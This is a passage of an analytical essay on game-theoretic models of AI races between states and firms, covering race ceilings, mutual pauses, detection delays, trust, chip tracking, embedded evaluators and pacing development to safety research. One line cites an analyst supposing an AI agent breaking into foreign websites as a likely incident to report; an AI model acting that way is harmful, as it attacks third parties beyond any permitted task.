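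In the running example, a worse disaster does deter. With m = 1, raising L from 4 to 10 lowers the race ceiling from 5.33 to 3.33, and an L of 20 lowers it to 0. The results differ because the rival responds differently when a state holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys anyway with the same chance of disaster, and the comparison leaves out the possibility that neither deploys, which would be worth 0 to both. At Fudenberg and Koh's ceiling, the rival stops as well. Tan accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was far behind would again weigh how bad a disaster would be.

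The cost can even encourage a state to go first if it thinks its rival is more careless. Suppose the state puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80 percent and its rival's at 70. Waiting and deploying a worthless AI then both have an expected payoff of −30, so the state would gain by deploying any AI with positive value. Each state may believe the other is more careless, and the states that fear disaster most would then have the strongest reason to hurry.

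One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, which makes being ahead worth less, as a smaller m does in the running example. In the example with equal safety, the loser would have to receive 40 percent of the prize for the states to wait as long as a planner acting for both would want.

### When pausing is a state's best reply

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk and slows the state down, but it can still win. They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with fairly little technological uncertainty.

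| Cost of catastrophe | States are level | Leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Each pauses only if the other does | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Each pauses only if the other does | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A large lead makes the leader more cautious but can make the laggard harder to restrain. If the states are level, each is willing to pause alongside the other once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6. A laggard with a 10 percent chance of winning is willing to pause only once the harm reaches about 3.7. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader also takes more care when it is further ahead, but the laggard never spoils the result, because a leader that knows where its rivals stand can always choose a safety level that keeps it in front.

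Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Their model probably makes this look easier to achieve than it is. In the model, a joint pause removes all the risk and one state still gets the prize, so the states lose only speed by pausing together. Each state also chooses only once, and the 15 percent risk is an estimate based on expert surveys. The result still refutes the claim that racing must be the best choice whatever the rival does.

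### If the rival will cross anyway

The hardest case for a cautious state is a rival that will not stop. Suppose the rival will climb to level 8 whatever the state does. The risk of disaster is then 80 percent whether the state stops at 3 or follows. With m = 1, the state's expected payoff is −3.6 if it stops and −1.6 if it keeps level with the rival. Under these assumptions, following is better even with m = 0, because keeping a buffer gives up the benefits of greater capability without reducing the risk.

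This is a reason to keep up with the rival, but not to overtake it. At level 8, a further advance would bring a gain of 2 per unit and an expected loss of 6. If the rival is certain to cross the threshold, rather than to reach a level that could be below or above it, the disaster will destroy a racing state's prize along with everything else, so the state can gain only what the extra capability brings before then.

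The argument also depends on both states sharing one threshold. If each state's systems had an independent threshold, two states at level 8 would have a 4 percent chance of both staying below their thresholds. If one stopped at level 3, the chance would be 14 percent. Real developers use different methods and safeguards, so the truth may lie between a shared threshold and independent ones. Fudenberg and Koh mention that a second developer near the frontier might add danger. They conjecture that this could also make coordination harder, because a state that stops makes the race safer for its rival, which may encourage the rival to continue.

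A rival that reacts changes the calculation most. The table compares how much safety a stop at 3 buys when m = 1.

| Rival's behavior | Risk if the state stops at 3 | Risk if it races |
|---|---|---|
| Stops whenever the state stops | 30% | 53% |
| Goes on to its own best level | 48% | 53% |
| Climbs to 8 whatever happens | 80% | 80% |

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) mainly reply to the case for racing by arguing that no rival is certain to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of thinking.) They therefore take no position on whether a state should race if its rival surely will. A state that races may also convince its rival that racing is necessary, and so bring about the race it feared. They argued in 2025 that no such race had started, citing modest government investment and the movement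 of researchers between countries.

Racing does slightly better than holding back in their own illustrative payoffs. Against a rival that holds back, racing and holding back are both worth 3. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. The case for restraint therefore depends on their claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race, or that a state can use cooperation or deterrence to stop the rival from racing. That claim is plausible, but they don't estimate how strongly a rival would respond.

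A large lead also weakens the argument, because the leader's own steps then set the frontier. If the state is at 3 and its rival at 2, stopping leaves the risk unchanged at least until the rival passes 3. With m = 1, the state would still want to advance to 4.5 if it could keep its lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies cannot currently prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their models. If the rival stole the new model, the state would have taken a 21 percent risk of disaster for a lead it then lost. Its expected stake would be about 6.7, compared with 7 if it had stayed at 3 and the rival had stolen that model instead. A leader that cannot protect its models therefore has less reason to race, and better security could strengthen its incentive to do so.

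Danger that persists after development stops can have the opposite effect. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each level of capability leaves a permanent yearly risk. The restraint on a developer is then the rate at which that risk grows with capability, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing risk. Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent and another unit of capability would add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk. With no existing risk, the step is worth taking if it raises the payoff by more than 40 percent, but that threshold falls to 20 percent when the existing risk is 5 percent a year. A state that already faces serious danger from its rival's systems has less to protect, so it may become more reckless.

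### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but say their model may also apply to states such as the United States and China. A firm can lose no more than its business, which corresponds to an L of zero. A government has to count the lives of its citizens, so its L should be larger. Its m may be larger too, because losing to a hostile state may be far worse than losing customers. A firm with L = 0 and m = 1 has the same race ceiling, 6.67, as a state with L = 10 and m = 4.

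For states, the size of m depends on what they can gain from a small lead. Supporters of racing expect the first state with AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this may require a very large lead, which theft and sabotage would make hard to keep. If they are right, m is small between close rivals, the case in which it determines the race ceiling. Rapid self-improvement might turn a small lead into a large one, but they argue that it would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI would not gain dominance.

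States also have powers that firms lack. A government can set one limit for all the developers in its territory. Two domestic firms with L = 0 and m = 1 might race to 6.67, but a government that puts L at 4 can stop both at 3 if there is no foreign rival. If there is one, the government can offer it an agreement, impose sanctions or threaten to sabotage the rival's data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence through sabotage threats is worth studying but doubt that it could last, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centers unnecessary. It could also lead to nuclear escalation if one side wrongly believed that the other was hiding a project.

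Treating a state as a single player leaves out its politics. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration faces an election every four years, which may favor decisions the country would later regret. A government that expects to lose office soon may place a high value on a lead it can announce before the vote.

Two governments may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Suppose m = 1 for both, but the more worried state has L = 4 and the less worried state has L = 0. The less worried state wants to continue until 6.67 as long as its rival keeps pace. The more worried state would prefer to stop at 5.33, but if it does, the other goes on to 6.33. Since following adds no risk of its own, the more worried state does better to keep pace, and both stop at the less worried state's limit of 6.67, with a 67 percent risk. If the more worried state could persuade its rival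 that L is really 4, both would stop at 5.33, a larger reduction than it could achieve by stopping early alone.

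## Seeing the rival stop, and trusting it to

Two states with L = 4 and a weight of 1 on being ahead stop together at the race ceiling of 5.33 if each immediately sees when the other stops. In practice, a state may take months to find out. If both advance by one unit a year and one stops at 5.33, but the other finds out only six months later, the second stops at 5.83 and the first state's expected payoff falls from 0.4 to −0.3.

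About 0.5 of this loss comes from the higher risk of disaster, which the rival's extra half unit raises from 53 to 58 percent for both states. The other 0.2 comes from the rival ending up half a unit ahead. Fudenberg and Koh describe whoever stops first as "doubly exposed" until the rival finds out.

In the second half of their paper, news of a stop arrives after a random delay, with the same chance of arriving in each month of waiting. The news is always true, but it doesn't reveal when the rival stopped. If no news has arrived, the rival may still be racing, or it may have stopped and the news is still on its way.

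### When neither ever stops

In one of their examples, a developer's profit grows at 0.5 a year with its own progress and shrinks at 0.25 a year with its rival's. The hazard rate is 1 a year while anyone is advancing, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Because the hazard rate exceeds the growth rate from the start, developers who saw each other perfectly would stop immediately.

Stopping together is worth 10 times current yearly profit, and racing forever is worth 1.2 times. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows what a developer gets if one stops first and the other stops once it finds out.

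| Average delay | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 5 years | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 20 years | 1.1 | 2.3 |

At an average delay of 15 years, a developer gains nothing by stopping first instead of racing forever. With a longer delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither developer ever stops and disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both stop still exist, but a developer that expects its rival to keep racing has no reason to stop first.

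The longest average delay at which stopping first is still worthwhile is

(h − a + b) / (r · a)

where h is the hazard rate, a is the growth from a developer's own progress, b is the loss from its rival's, and r is the discount rate. The limit of 15 years is so long because racing is close to suicidal in this example, with a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. If the hazard rate were 0.55, the limit would be 6 years. If it stayed at 1 but the developers discounted the future at 50 percent a year, the limit would be 3 years.

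Endless racing also appeals to these developers because they earn profits until disaster strikes. In the running example, a state gains nothing from a race that ends in disaster and loses 4, so stopping first is better as long as the rival might respond in time. A government that cares much more about its citizens' lives than about a few years of profit should therefore be willing to stop first, even if its rival would be slow to learn that it had stopped.

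### Each prefers to stop second

Faster news rules out endless racing in this example, but at every delay in the table, a developer does better by stopping second than by stopping first. Both developers may therefore continue past the race ceiling, each hoping that the other will stop first.

Learning quickly that a rival has stopped limits how long developers hold out. When the news takes five weeks on average, stopping second is worth only 0.6 more than stopping first. Each developer loses about 7.5 in a year of racing together, so a month of racing is enough to use up the whole advantage.

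Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the race ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. In the example, this loose bound is about 15 days of progress for an average delay of one day and about 32 days for a delay of two. It gives no limit for average delays longer than about 20 days, although the developers still stop eventually.

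### A rival that might never stop

A state may also doubt that its rival will stop even after hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each developer has some chance of being a "crazy" type that never stops. A government that believed there was no danger threshold would behave the same way.

Suppose two developers have agreed to stop today, and news takes two years on average. The table uses the same example as before.

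| What the developer does | Value if the rival is willing to stop | Value if the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stops today, as agreed | 10 | 0.7 |
| Waits for news that the rival has stopped | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Stops first without an agreement | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Races forever | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A developer that keeps the agreement instead of waiting for proof gains about 4.5 if the rival is willing to stop and loses about 0.4 if the rival is not. It should keep the agreement if it thinks the rival has at least a 9 percent chance of being willing. Stopping first, without an agreement, is better than racing forever only if that chance is at least 17 percent.

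If trust is below 9 percent, both developers race to disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 percent, neither will stop first, so they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17 percent, a developer would rather stop first than wait too long for its rival, so endless racing becomes unlikely. If both developers are willing to stop, the probability that they race forever is at most 24 percent when trust is 30 percent, and at most 4 percent when trust is 50 percent.

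But high trust does not make the race safe. If one developer really is the type that never stops, it will keep advancing the frontier until there is a disaster, whatever the other does. If each has a 50 percent chance of being that type, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one is.

Better monitoring makes it easier to stop first but harder to stop together.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
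|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Suppose each developer thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If there is a four-year delay before either can see that the other has stopped, they can stop together, because waiting for proof would mean years of danger. If the delay falls to two years or one, the wait is short enough that each prefers to see the other stop first. They can then no longer agree to stop together, and the only remaining outcome is a race to disaster. At six months, the rival responds so quickly that stopping first is worthwhile, and early stopping becomes possible again.

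This is an argument against improving monitoring only partway, but it applies to a narrow range of trust. In this example, better monitoring does harm only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. If the hazard rate were 0.55 instead of 1, the range would be about 53 to 58 percent. Developers need much more trust before stopping when the danger is less extreme, because they lose more by stopping alone and gain less by stopping together.

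### Adding the delay to the buffer

If a state learns of a rival's halt or breach only after some months, it has to account for the progress made in those months. Suppose two states agree to stop at the same level and want to keep the frontier from passing 3. Each could advance by one unit a year if it cheated, a breach takes four months on average to detect, and a state stops as soon as the other catches it.

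An average breach would add a third of a unit of progress. But if the delay in catching a breach is random in the way Fudenberg and Koh assume, 37 percent of breaches last longer than average. To be 90 percent sure of catching a breach in time, the states must allow for 2.3 times the average delay, or about nine months. A breach that long would add 0.77 units, so they should agree to stop at 2.23.

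The pace of progress matters as much as the delay. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). The table shows how a similar acceleration would affect the agreed level.

| Average time to detect a breach | Units of progress per year | Progress to allow for | Level to agree on |
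|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 0.77 | 2.23 |
| 2 months | 1 | 0.38 | 2.62 |
| 4 months | 1.9 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 2 months | 1.9 | 0.73 | 2.27 |

Verification can therefore replace part of the buffer. Halving the delay lets the states develop AI further at the same risk, but an acceleration like Anthropic's would cancel almost all of that gain. A lower agreed level also helps only if a state that is caught then stops.

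The detection delay also determines how much a cheat can gain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that agree to slow down to a fraction g of full speed. A firm that secretly races gains a lasting lead equal to the delay times 1 − g. If the agreed speed is 40 percent and detection takes six months, the lead is 3.6 months of full-speed work, compared with six months under an agreement to halt completely. In this model, racing together remains an equilibrium however short the delay is, so fast detection makes restraint possible but does not ensure it.

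### Watching chips and data centers

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and few companies make them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose verifying compliance by tracking these chips. States would find existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. No one would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-class chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

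Finding the chips would not by itself show that a state had stopped, because a data center can use the same chips to train a new model or run an old one. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart. Scher and colleagues expect them to need continuous physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves. A rival might reasonably fear that such inspectors would learn other secrets.

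Chip monitoring can also miss progress that comes from better methods. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's contribution to research. A foreign government that counted only chips could have missed the change. Scher and colleagues want to restrict some AI research as well, but a few researchers working on an algorithm are much harder to detect than a large data center.

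They estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States needed longer than that to find out whether China had also paused, it could lose its whole lead.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators who work inside a company can see research that counting its chips would not reveal. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. He called this "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

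Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator can examine the models that a company uses internally and check whether the company's monitoring covers all of them. The most useful discovery for a rival would be a large training run that the company had promised not to start.

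Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. In October, it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to model architecture or customer data, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly.

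OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Apollo's team of six will work there for four months, and METR will first examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. For example, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

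In an earlier study of Anthropic, separate from the new arrangement, METR had deep access and learned about three unreleased models, the first of which had finished training in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A rival that relied on published reviews would have learned this 113 days late. At 1.9 units a year, that delay is almost 0.6 units of progress.

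Evaluators could alert a government sooner than they publish, but they would still have to convince a rival. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This makes verification between states harder, because the evidence that would best show how fast a developer is moving may also help its rival catch up.

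SE Gyges objects that METR is too small and too socially close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. A month later, Anthropic granted a public right to dispute redactions, which answers only part of this objection. A foreign government would have even more reason to doubt, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators may take longer to notice a breach.

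### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry expected the next round of talks in November. That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

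An incident channel can carry a warning quickly, but only after a government has learned of the incident and decided to share it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks an AI agent that broke into foreign websites would be a likely case. The channel would not reveal a secret training run that went smoothly, because that would not be an incident.

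Exchanging testing methods could matter more for a stopping rule. Two states that test their models the same way could at least agree on what level 3 means, although each would still need evidence that the other had tested its strongest model. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow, but he sees the talks as a way to build confidence. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, confidence could help even without faster detection, since two developers who trust each other enough can stop together on an agreed date without waiting for proof.

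## Pausing until safety research catches up

Two rivals may find a stop easier to accept if it can end. So far the danger threshold has been fixed, so a state that stops at level 3 never has a reason to start again. But safety research may gradually make higher levels safe. A state could then practice pacing, advancing capability only as fast as safety work. Amodei called for pacing in September 2026.

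In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and a safe level that rises at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' full speed. The firms face no danger while the frontier is at or below the safe level. When the frontier is above it, both face a hazard that never falls, and usually grows, as the gap widens. A firm can pause and resume whenever it likes, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model a stop was final.

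A pause that begins above the safe level carries risk until the safe level catches up. Suppose the safe level is 3 and rises by half a unit a year, AI has reached level 4, and the hazard is 3 percent a year for each unit above the safe level. Under a fixed threshold, a state that had reached level 4 safely could stay there without risk. Here, a state at level 4 has to wait two years for the hazard to fall from 3 percent a year to zero, with about a 3 percent chance of disaster during the wait. If AI had reached level 5, the wait would be four years and the chance about 11 percent. A state that had advanced from level 3 only as fast as the safe level rose would have reached level 4 after two years with no risk.

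### Leader, follower and tied rivals

In the paper's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. As in the earlier model, this firm adds no danger. The other firm's choice depends on how far the frontier is from the safe level.

| Frontier | Leader with a rival behind | Two firms that are level |
|---|---|---|
| Below the safe level | Races | Both race |
| At the safe level | Advances at speed g while the rival catches up, unless its lead is too large to give up | Both advance at speed g |
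| A little above | Pauses, sometimes after racing slightly further | Both pause |
| Far above | Races | Both race |

The leader gives up its lead in exchange for a safe future in which both firms pace their development. The trade is worthwhile only if the rival slows down once it catches up.

### When firms pace without an agreement

Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows from its own development at full speed, and β the rate at which a racing rival reduces that profit. Two firms that pace together advance at speed g instead of 1, so each loses (1 − g)(α − β) of profit growth. If both race, they keep that growth but face the hazard.

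The hazard changes during a race, so the paper summarizes it in a single number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safe level worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. Pacing can last only if the effective hazard is at least

(1 − g)(α − β)

A leader whose rival will race whatever happens has more to lose by slowing down. The rival's progress reduces its profit in any case, so slowing down costs it (1 − g)α of growth. Racing by everyone therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds

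(1 − g)α

With α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are as follows.

| Effective hazard if g = 0.5 | Effective hazard if g = 0.9 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Both are equilibria |
| Above 1 | Above 0.2 | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing by everyone is not |

These results assume that firms' strategies depend only on their current positions and the safe level. The paper doesn't specify the unit of time. If it is a decade, a firm's own racing adds about 20 percent a year to its profit, its rival's racing subtracts about 10 percent a year, and the cutoffs for g = 0.5 are hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year. If profits responded more strongly to capability, both cutoffs would rise in proportion, so firms in a booming market would pace only at higher levels of danger.

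In one of the paper's cases, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs. The leader is exactly at the safe level, with a lead of 0.1, or one year of full-speed work if the unit is a decade. If it slows down while its rival keeps racing, the rival catches up after two years, and then both race. The leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start.

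If the rival would pace after catching up, the paper's formulas give the leader a payoff of about 0.370 for slowing down, which is better than racing. The danger is the same in both cases, and only the leader's expectation about its rival differs. An agreement could help even without penalties, because each firm wants to pace if it expects the other to.

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing to both firms. But if a firm's own progress raises its profit fast enough, both firms can earn more by taking turns racing above the safe level.

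Faster safety research favors pacing, although it also makes racing less dangerous. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the same example, the frontier pulls away from the safe level more slowly, and the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.26. The upper cutoff falls further, to 0.2, because firms give up little growth by pacing, so racing by everyone is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard rose by less than 4 per unit of distance, instead of the example's 6.4, racing by everyone would remain an equilibrium however close safety research came to full speed.

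### Too far ahead to wait

Firms far above the safe level may keep racing even though they know they are in danger. The table is for two tied firms that face a constant hazard of 9 percent a year anywhere above the safe level and discount the future at 30 percent a year, with the other rates unchanged. Values are multiples of current yearly profit.

| Years until the safe level catches up | Chance of disaster during the pause | Value of pausing, then pacing | Value of racing forever |
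|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 9% | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 16% | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 36% | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The firms pause only if the wait is shorter than about 15 months. In a longer pause, they face the hazard for years without any growth in profit, and the safe period comes too late to be worth much to them. A leader also loses some of its lead during a pause. With these numbers, a leader at the safe level with a lead of more than about three years of full-speed work would keep racing even if its rival was willing to pace later.

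Racing forever ends in disaster, which the firms accept because they discount the future heavily and lose only their profits. A government that also counted its citizens' lives would choose even a five-year pause with a 36 percent risk. The paper notes that firms would also find pacing easier to sustain if they bore some of the losses to society.

Even a planner who wants only to minimize risk can find that it is too late to pause. Gan models a single developer that takes 18 months at full speed to get from automated software engineering to AI that surpasses human experts. One more month of pause lowers the total hazard by

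m · A − w

where m is the protection gained from a month of safety research, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still for a month. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Near the end, the current model is already dangerous and little hazard lies ahead, so the value turns negative at about month 16. If the developer used the pause only to serve more customers, it would turn negative about a month earlier.

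If danger continued after AI surpassed the experts, contrary to Gan's assumption, A would be larger and a late pause could still be worthwhile.

### Models that rivals cannot see

In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. This delay gives a firm that races in secret a lasting lead. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last, however short the lag. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can last whatever the lag. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and always stays below the upper one, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough.

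The table applies the paper's formula to a constant hazard, with g = 0.5 and the same yearly rates as before.

| Hazard per year above the safe level | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Transparency therefore matters most when firms only just prefer pacing to racing. Embedded evaluators who cut the lag from a year to a month could make pacing possible at a hazard of 5.5 percent, but would not affect whether it could last at 9 percent. These figures hold only if each firm knows the hazard and trusts its rival to pace. They also include the lag only as an opportunity to cheat, although an undeployed model may already be dangerous inside the company.

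Gan considers a more extreme form of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. In his model, no lab can then get ahead and each lab's research advances every lab, so racing labs slow to the pace they would choose together. He notes that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

### An uncertain safe level

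In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know exactly where the safe level is, so they can follow it without a buffer. A real government would not know, and would have to stay below its best estimate. But a buffer sacrifices less when the safe level is rising. Suppose a government believes the safe level is 3 and rises by half a unit a year, but could be wrong by one unit. If it stays one unit below its estimate, it reaches each level two years later than it would without the buffer. If the safe level were fixed, it would give up that unit permanently.

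The speed of safety research is also uncertain, and the effect of misestimating it grows over time. If the safe level actually rises by 0.3 units a year while capability rises by 0.5, a one-unit buffer is gone after five years. The government would have to keep checking whether safety research was on schedule, and there is no agreed way to measure this.

In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard at about 1.6 percent per company and not to delay any capability milestone by more than a year. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule and must accept either more danger or a longer delay. A pause with a fixed end date may therefore end before safety research has caught up.

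### More than two developers

Pacing probably becomes harder with more developers. Gan finds that each additional lab gives the others a stronger reason to race. In his main case, three racing labs get from automated software engineering to superhuman AI in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would extend the transition to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, the others would slow down too, but not by as much.

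In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The remedies they consider include consolidation and commitment devices, which improve welfare in some circumstances. The two-player model would fit better if each government set one pace for its own companies.

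### Whether safety research needs stronger models

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research moves at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. Many opponents of an early pause think this is wrong. Researchers who can study only weak models may never see how stronger ones fail, and stronger models could do part of the safety research. If so, a pause would slow safety research.

This is why Bostrom often favors building the system quickly and pausing afterward. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, when safety research would progress very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. A government that can delay for only one year would waste much of it by pausing early. Bostrom adds that people might conclude that an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause,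 so that AI would advance explosively when it ended.

One reply is that researchers can still learn plenty from existing models. *We're not ready* argued in 2023 that they could learn a huge amount about alignment from the models of that time, and today's models are much stronger. Another reply is that AI able to speed up safety research will also speed up capability research, perhaps by more, since capability gains are easier to measure. If both went twice as fast, g would still be 0.5, and the speedup would not help safety catch up with capability.

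The two sides also disagree about whether AI will become useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous. One commenter on *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost* thinks current evidence mostly rules out AI becoming dangerous before it speeds up research much. Another thinks AI will most likely become dangerous first, because the safety of current models is little evidence about the safety of a model that could double the speed of alignment research. If AI does become dangerous first, a pause that waits for better AI research assistants would start too late.

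Gan calculates how much would be lost by pausing early. In his scenario, the developer pauses for a year and moves the computing power it used for capability research to safety work. Without the pause, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause comes at the start | Risk if it comes in the best month |
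|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

In this scenario, even if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research, waiting to pause is justified only if early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, pausing at the start adds only 3 percentage points more risk than waiting. The scenario's numbers are assumptions, and a much larger productivity gain could favor a later pause more strongly. But a government unsure when to pause has some reason to do it early, since its last chance to pause usefully may pass without warning.

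Even if safety researchers can make a level safe only by studying models at that level, this does not justify moving far ahead of the safe level. In the earlier example, moving from level 3 to 4 in one step and then waiting two years carries a 3 percent risk. Taking two steps of half a unit, with a year's wait after each, takes just as long but carries half the risk. Small steps lower the total risk here, unlike under a fixed threshold, because safety research can catch up between them. They would help much less if researchers learned most of what they needed only from the final system, as in Bostrom's windfall.

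## Whether an uncertain threshold makes rivals more careful

A shared danger threshold could restrain two rivals without an agreement if they knew where it was. Suppose two states with L = 4 and a weight of 1 on being ahead both know that the threshold lies at 5. Each advances almost to 5 and stops, because with another step it would gain very little and lose everything. Neither has much reason to fear that the other will go on, since the other would lose everything too.

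If the states know only that the threshold lies between 0 and 10, a small advance no longer means certain disaster. The state that advances keeps the gain while both share the added risk, so they race to 5.33. The table shows intermediate cases, all with a mean threshold of 5.

| Range of the threshold | Level if the states decide together | Risk | Level if they race | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
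| Exactly 5 | 5 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| 4 to 6 | 4 | 0% | 4 | 0% |
| 3 to 7 | 3 | 0% | 3.33 | 8% |
| 2 to 8 | 2 | 0% | 4 | 33% |
| 1 to 9 | 2.5 | 19% | 4.67 | 46% |
| 0 to 10 | 3 | 30% | 5.33 | 53% |

When the uncertainty is small, the rivals avoid any risk by stopping at the lowest point where the threshold could be. Once the range of possible thresholds is more than 3.6 units wide, they start to risk crossing the threshold. States that decided together would take no risk until the range was 6 units wide.

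An uncertain threshold makes these rivals less careful than a known one would, but more careful than having no threshold, since without one they would never stop.

### Barrett's climate treaties

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds the same contrast among countries cutting emissions. Each cut benefits every country a little and costs more than the last. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss.

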